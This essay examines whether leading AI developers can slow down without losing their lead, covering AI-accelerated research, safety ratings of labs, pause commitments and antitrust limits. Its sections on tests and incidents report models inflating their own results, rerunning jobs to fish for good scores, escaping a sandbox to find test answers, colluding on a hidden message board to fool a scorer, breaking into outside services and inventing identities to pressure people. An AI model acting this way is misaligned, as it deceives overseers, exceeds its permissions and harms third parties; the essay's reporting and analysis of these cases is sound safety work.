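Speeding up part of the work has a limited effect on the whole. If AI does 80% of research ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the total time falls to 28% and research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, research could go only five times as fast. The slow part might be waiting for chips to finish a training run or for people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

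These limits affect followers too, so they help a follower catch up only if the leader reaches them first, for instance because it has already made the easiest discoveries. IFP also mentions a shortage of training data, and the possibility that gains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, won't carry over to messier work.

Methods still spread between companies, although probably less than when Kokotajlo wrote his review. Followers can also build their own research tools. OpenAI has GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips. But these tools aren't equally good. Prime Intellect gave several models a long optimisation task, which was to train a small language model in fewer steps. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record at the time was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5, both from Anthropic, did far better than the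 other models, including Kimi K3 and Sol. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5, but Anthropic restricts the use of the model's answers to train competing models. Anthropic can also use newer models that nobody else has.

### How much research AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Doing that 26% instantly would have made research at most 35% faster if Claude had contributed nothing else. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the 26% share isn't enough to calculate the overall speedup.

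METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

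All of this concerns well-specified tasks, and other measurements show less of a speedup. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR says it could also mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

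Anthropic's code output also suggests that research has sped up, though less clearly. The company said that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies research output per person more than doubled, if the code is as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

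Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of research speed due to AI as a warning threshold. In a report in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

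In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for a doubling, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding is a much stronger assumption than a single doubling, which is the case the table above covers. It means that a company's speed keeps doubling at shorter and shorter intervals, which requires r to stay above 1. METR's evidence supports a single doubling much better than compounding, although METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

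AI is much less impressive when it has to do research without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which a model had to invent a new post-training method. The result was compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by people in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the paper on that method, and each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

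Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement. On a generous reading Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from repeating almost identical runs until one scored well. Fable 5 did the same and described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models then wrote reports that made their methods sound newer and more useful than they were. A person would have to check everything, which would take up some of the time saved.

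Newer models still fell short, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had difficulty both thinking of an idea and carrying out a known one.

The test covers a single invention, and companies have published better results. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about the same time. At difficult moments in real research sessions, Claude chose a next step at least as good as the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025. But Anthropic chose which results to publish, and Epoch's later work is consistent with its earlier test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong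 (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A company can double its speed even if none of its models can work alone, as long as people choose the direction and check the results. That fits both METR's estimate and Epoch's test. It also means skilled researchers still matter, so a follower with good people but fewer chips has so far lost less ground than it would under full automation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

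So far, automated research hasn't visibly widened the gaps between American companies. In late 2025, when Anthropic's acceleration began, its best model was behind Google's on the ECI. A year later, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were roughly tied at the top. Whatever sped Anthropic up helped it catch up, and OpenAI, which has its own research models, kept pace with it. The US lead over China is more likely to grow, because Chinese companies have fewer chips for running automated researchers, but public estimates of the lead in 2026 differ too much to show whether it has begun to.

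## Are the followers less careful?

The case for staying in the lead depends on the assumption that whoever replaced the leader would be less careful. You can check that assumption against what developers say and publish, what they spend on safety, and how their models behave.

Developers' public statements are the weakest evidence of how careful they are. Elon Musk was warning about AI before he co-founded OpenAI, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence that his company xAI has a meaningful safety team. It also found that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't match the companies' commercial behavior or what they say about proposed laws.

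### Two safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published policy for spotting and limiting catastrophic risks. The institute averaged the experts' grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

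The table also lists the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and each company's distance from the leading models. The distances come from different tests and are only a rough guide.

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Place in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | In front (June 2026) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | Roughly level with Anthropic |
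| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | At least 2.5 months behind (May 2026) |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | About 2 months behind (April 2026) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D−) | About 6 months behind (July 2026) |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 (D−) | No comparable estimate |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | Level in July 2025, no recent estimate |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | About 8 months behind (May 2026) |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 (F) | No comparable estimate |
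| Moonshot | Not rated | Not rated | 1 to 6 months behind (July 2026) |

Companies with more capable models generally have higher safety scores. The three with the strongest models have the three highest scores, and DeepSeek is well behind on both measures. But Meta scored much lower than Google even though it was about as close to the frontier, and xAI got a D for safety a few months after its model had the top capability score in the world.

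Scores haven't risen with capability. Models improved a great deal between the two editions, but Anthropic's score stayed the same and DeepSeek's fell by more than half. Some of the changes may come from two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C means little, since its score fell by only 0.03.

If Anthropic stopped, its most likely replacement would be OpenAI, which scored only 0.38 points lower on the index. xAI scored 1.63 points below OpenAI. A leader that waits a month or two therefore risks being passed by a company with a similar rating, and would probably have to wait longer before a much lower-rated one passed it. Moonshot, the closest Chinese follower, could be an exception because the index doesn't cover it.

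The scores also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company could score poorly. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed. The institute also isn't neutral about AI companies. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, told Axios for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that he wants governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous AI. That could lower every company's grades, but it wouldn't obviously favour Anthropic over xAI.

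Above all, nobody can tell from a grade how many months a company would delay deployment for safety. A company with a C might wait no longer than one with an F. The grades for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, suggest that none of the companies is well prepared. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

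The nonprofit SaferAI produced a narrower rating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Meta, a follower, scored 21% and Google DeepMind, one of the leaders, scored 20%, so their written frameworks rated about equally. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

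This rating covers what companies promise, and a company can break a promise or carry out a good one poorly. Stelling and colleagues also found that many promises were vague, using phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Several companies judge their own risk relative to their competitors', so one careless follower could lower standards across the industry, including among the leaders.

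### xAI and Meta

xAI has published a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute's experts found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about release. A model could therefore cross a threshold without anything happening. They also found large gaps in its testing, including no data on whether its models can do AI research. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and the company apologised.

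Meta moved from sixth place to fourth. Its framework now covers loss of control over a model, and the company pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the experts criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging it, which they thought undermined an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy.

### DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba

None of these three companies had published a safety framework by June 2026. The experts wrote that the companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative, and called leaving existential safety to the government "complete passivity". Alibaba, however, disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

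In September 2025, the US government's CAISI tested DeepSeek's most secure model at the time with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models answered 8%. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions for an AI agent to find while it works. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. The Commerce Secretary used the results to announce that "American AI dominates", so the government had an interest in them, but that hardly explains such large gaps. However, these results are for a model from May 2025.

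Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and that no publicly known hijacking attack succeeded against it. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, although less often than other Chinese models.

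CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on. The comparison is fair for the version of GLM-5.2 that anyone can download, but not for Z.ai's own service, which may also have filters.

### Moonshot's change of course

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had few effective safeguards against hacking. UK AISI and CAISI reported in July 2026 that nothing stopped it from attempting the attacks in their tests. In August, the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reported that the model had escaped a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and reached the internet. It did no direct harm. The model was looking for the test's answers, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

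Moonshot took more care with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company had noticed its models getting steadily better at hacking as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

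To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot gave models three attempts to break into programs with recently disclosed flaws. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released version on 81%, so the removal doubled the failure rate. But Moonshot's previous model, K3, had succeeded on only 33.3%. The removal undid about a sixth of the improvement, and the model Moonshot published was still far better at hacking than K3.

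Without the removal, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test by DeepSeek's own count.

Moonshot also said that it aims not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). So far it seems to have kept to this. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that on three simulated networks the model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. But K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, and under its rule Moonshot can release more dangerous models once American companies have built similar ones. In April, Anthropic had thought Mythos 5's predecessor too good at hacking to release to the public.

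### The leaders' own failures

The most serious known incident happened at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning.

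According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents working on separate copies of the test used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer but seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

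METR's agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, mostly over a single week. It didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, which matters more for judging how careful the company was. Other evidence about the safeguards is unflattering. OpenAI staff later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The company had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" and, according to Forlini, apparently didn't know about the board. Hugging Face's chief executive called keeping track of agents' logs a basic part of the job.

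Anthropic and Meta have had similar problems. Both have reported that models escaped from test environments, according to Axios. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) describes how a Meta model still in development hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company wrongly left it with internet access. UK AISI also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure people into accepting malicious code.

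Counting these incidents is a poor way to rank companies, because the leaders have the most capable agents and outsiders test those agents often. The leaders also disclose some of their failures, whereas a company that never looks for such behaviour has nothing to disclose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions that METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. Kimi K3's escape suggests that followers' models do the same things once they are capable enough.

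The incidents do weaken the argument that the world is safer with a particular company in front. OpenAI has one of the three best safety scores, but its models attacked five outside services. The index couldn't reflect this, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, five weeks before the attack began.

### What safety costs

Spending would show companies' concern better than their statements do, but they publish very little about it. OpenAI is a partial exception. After the incident, it paused some training for two weeks and introduced closer monitoring and better-isolated test environments. It expects these to add about 20% to the computing power needed for parts of its training.

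The formula from Pilz and colleagues roughly estimates what a follower could gain by skipping such measures. If the measures made all of a company's training 20% more expensive, the company would lose 3.6 × log₂(1.2) months of progress, or a little under one month. The real figure should be lower, because the 20% applies only to parts of training. A month is small compared with a four-month lead over a Chinese rival, but it is a large share of the 47 days that typically separate one American leader from the next.

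No follower has published a comparable figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta or Moonshot spends a smaller share of its resources on safety than OpenAI does.

### Less concern, or less need?

Followers might do less visible safety work because they care less, or because weaker models need fewer safeguards. If weaker models are the reason, a follower should become more careful as it approaches a dangerous capability, and its safety delay will be longer than its present behaviour suggests. If it cares less, the delay will stay short.

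The fairest test is to compare models of equal ability. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was also one of the American models in its safeguards tests. GLM-5.2 still answered far more of the sensitive biology questions, so a general lack of ability probably isn't the whole explanation. But models that are equally good at hacking may not be equally good at biology, and CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

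Some followers have become more careful as their models improved. Moonshot announced its data removal for a model that would otherwise have scored almost three times as high as K3 on its hacking test. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Government pressure may also have contributed. In mid-October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that find software flaws. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week later, so it must have filtered the training data before the proposal appeared, although it may have known the proposal was coming.

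Less concern about safety explains xAI's case better than less capable models do, because xAI reached the frontier in 2025 and has since received a lower safety score. For Moonshot and Z.ai, less capable models probably explain part of the difference. DeepSeek is harder to judge because it discloses so little. But if its V4.1-Flash model is as good at hacking as Moonshot's test suggests, DeepSeek can no longer say its models are too weak to need a safety framework.

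### Careful deployment with open weights

A company that keeps its weights private can release a model gradually, watch how people use it, block dangerous requests, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A company that publishes the weights gives up these controls. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its refusals, so DeepSeek's 94% and GLM-5.2's better results both matter less. CAISI treats its results for open models as a minimum estimate of how easily people can misuse them, because it tests only misuse through prompts.

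So an open-weight developer has to finish its safety work before publication and put the protection into the model itself. Removing dangerous training data protects better than teaching the model to refuse, because a user can't unlock a skill the model never learned and would have to train it in. But Moonshot's results show the difficulty with this approach, because general programming data seems to teach a model much of what it needs for hacking.

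Developers can also offer a model through their own service for a while before publishing its weights. Moonshot waited at most 12 days with K3.1 Pro, which is very little time to learn how people misuse a model. A company that waited six months could deploy just as early and keep control of the model while it looked for problems.

Open weights have safety benefits as well. Moonshot argues that they help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention, and UK AISI says they are useful for some kinds of safety research. But developers that release their weights aren't always open about other things. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes DeepSeek and Meta, both major open-weight developers, as quite opaque.

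Once the weights are public, the developer's carefulness matters less than that of the least careful person who downloads them. A leader can't change this by being more careful with its own model, but it can use its lead to help people prepare. UK AISI found in December that the gap of four to seven months had broadly held for hacking. Defenders therefore have about that long to find and fix software flaws with the leader's model before anyone can use an equally good one without safeguards.

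## What leaders have done with their lead

A leader's caution only helps if the leader is willing to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said in writing when they would hold a system back, but both made some of those promises depend on what their rivals do. In 2026, both slowed down only some of their work, usually for a few weeks at a time.

### What the companies promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise therefore didn't apply to careless rivals, and it required nothing of OpenAI while OpenAI was ahead.

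OpenAI has since published a new list of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which doesn't repeat the promise. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before it continues, but he doesn't say what would start such a period.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has more definite rules. It sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them. A model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if,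 for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

OpenAI may relax these requirements for a given kind of ability if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI therefore can't relax its safeguards just because it fears that a careless rival is coming, but once one arrives, it could cut them almost to the rival's level, much as developers do in Polborn's model.

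Anthropic's original 2023 policy depended much less on what its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy did let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

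The new commitments, in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), require delay only for "highly capable" models. In the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic's obligations then depend on its competitors.

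| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and... | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Yes, until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
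| a competitor is close behind and may be careless | No |

Anthropic has therefore promised to use a long lead to work on safety, but it has not promised to delay when a careless rival is close. It will seldom have clear evidence that no one is close, because companies keep their newest models private. The policy doesn't specify how long a "significant" lead is. Suppose Anthropic were 47 days ahead, the recent median lead between American companies, and considered anything under a month insignificant. If it stopped while its rivals continued, it would have to wait only about 17 days before its lead fell to a month.

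Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the decision. Anthropic must also explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors'. It acknowledges in the policy that the situation behind the change, in which it pauses while less careful developers continue, "has not yet arisen".

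Something similar did happen at about the same time with a customer, the US Defense Department. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* reports that Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement allows broad military use. Anthropic also benefited from its refusal, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

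### What they did in 2026

Anthropic was responsible for the year's first delay. Because of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, the public had to wait nine weeks for a similar model, Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. OpenAI had released a roughly comparable model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to the public 47 days earlier, on 23 April.

This is the clearest example so far of a leader holding back and a rival deploying first. Anthropic lost time with customers, but its staff kept using Mythos Preview, and by June the company had the best public model. OpenAI's safety rating is only slightly lower than Anthropic's, so it isn't the careless rival people usually have in mind.

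*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI slowed down after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It then restarted this work piece by piece as it improved security. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

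On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Astra had played no part in the July breach. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards at the Critical level, so a written promise probably affected what the company did in this case.

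Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic initially said, on 14 August, that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which in 2025 it had expected to update before any of its models reached the Critical level.

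Around the start of September, Anthropic said that it had slowed down too. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, it had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models after three incidents of its own that it had disclosed in July. It had also paused the riskier environments in which unreleased models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Most training had resumed after several weeks, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

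Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security goals before returning to its old job. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the moves began in April, months before Anthropic disclosed its incidents.

Anthropic's two statements don't strictly contradict each other. It first denied needing a pause on its most capable models, then disclosed pauses in parts of training. But a reader of the August statement would hardly have guessed that Anthropic had recently paused some of its training and perhaps had not yet resumed it.

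On 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical and said it would release the model soon. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August.

Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos at about the same time, with safeguards that interrupted users less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports Anthropic's figures of 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on hacking. Customers had complained that the original models refused too many legitimate requests. If most of the interventions Anthropic removed were mistakes, the change may not have made the models more dangerous.

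### Did a rival gain?

These delays are the closest thing to a real test of whether a leader can slow down without losing its lead. The table gives the length of each delay, as far as the companies have disclosed it. The upper limit for OpenAI's largest run is based on the assumption that the company stopped the run no earlier than the start of the Hugging Face attack.

| What the company held back | For how long |
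|---|---|
| Anthropic: public release of a model like Mythos Preview | 63 days |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than 2 weeks, at most about 7 |
| OpenAI: other parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused in September |

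No rival visibly pulled ahead as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic followed nearly the same path on the Intelligence Index in July, and their best models were roughly tied at the end of the year. Public scores, however, are too imprecise to detect a small loss. At scaling01's estimate of 14.3 ECI points a year for OpenAI, two weeks without progress would set OpenAI back about half a point, and seven weeks about two points, but Epoch's confidence interval for a single model is roughly 10 points wide.

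OpenAI also stopped only some of its training, so its progress was probably delayed by less time than the stoppage lasted. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the whole slowdown.

Another problem is that both companies slowed down around the same time. If each lost three weeks, neither would have gained on the other, however much the pauses set them back. A better test would compare them with Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, but each developer's progress depends on many other things, and the pauses were short.

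Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect one company's restraint to encourage another's. The pauses also don't show whether this happens, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed incidents of their own in July, which are enough to explain why both paused.

Much of this was repair work. OpenAI's test environments had let its models attack other companies, so it had a strong reason to fix those environments whatever its rivals were doing. The decision to slow Astra is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model had harmed anyone.

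The pause may have helped. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the pause can explain at most part of the improvement.

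These cases show at most that a leading company can delay some of its work for a few weeks without obviously losing its place, as the basic condition predicts for delays shorter than the lead. A rival should overtake a leader that stops all its capability work for longer than its lead, but neither company did this.

### From separate pauses to a common pace

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says this was because none of the companies could be confident the others would follow.

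Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter within hours. Both companies' own incidents had already given them a reason to stop, though some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer's pauses.

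In a September essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei argued that the whole industry had to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align models and having outsiders confirm it, while training continues.

The only one of Amodei's three steps that Anthropic took on alone was letting evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators make it easier to check whether a company is slowing down, but they don't limit its speed. The second step would set limits, but it needs other companies and, in some cases, government support. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would let developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also means Anthropic hasn't promised to give up any of its own lead if the others refuse.

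Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and outlines a law that would require developers to assess their risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

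He also explains that he wants a careful company in front because competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy its good practices. He calls this strategy a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

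Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still improve its rivals' habits to some extent without leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that if Anthropic can do this from second place, it has less reason to race for first. The strength of this objection depends on how much influence a company loses when it falls behind, and Amodei's only evidence on that is his own experience. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's standards far too low, so he sees little benefit in having others copy them.

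Other companies have supported slowing down in general terms, which is much easier than agreeing to a specific limit on speed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has long argued that cooperation becomes more important as superhuman AI gets closer. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no limit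 on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. The Accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. Auditing could still be useful without a limit on how fast companies develop AI, because they will need some way to check on each other if they ever agree to one. No Chinese developer signed, but the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

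### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

American competition law makes a joint pause risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds as illegal without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. In a joint pause, AI companies would promise each other to stop developing and releasing products.

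The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has found a way to make them safe. Felstead compares three versions:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
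- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- The companies formally agree to pause together. This carries the most risk.

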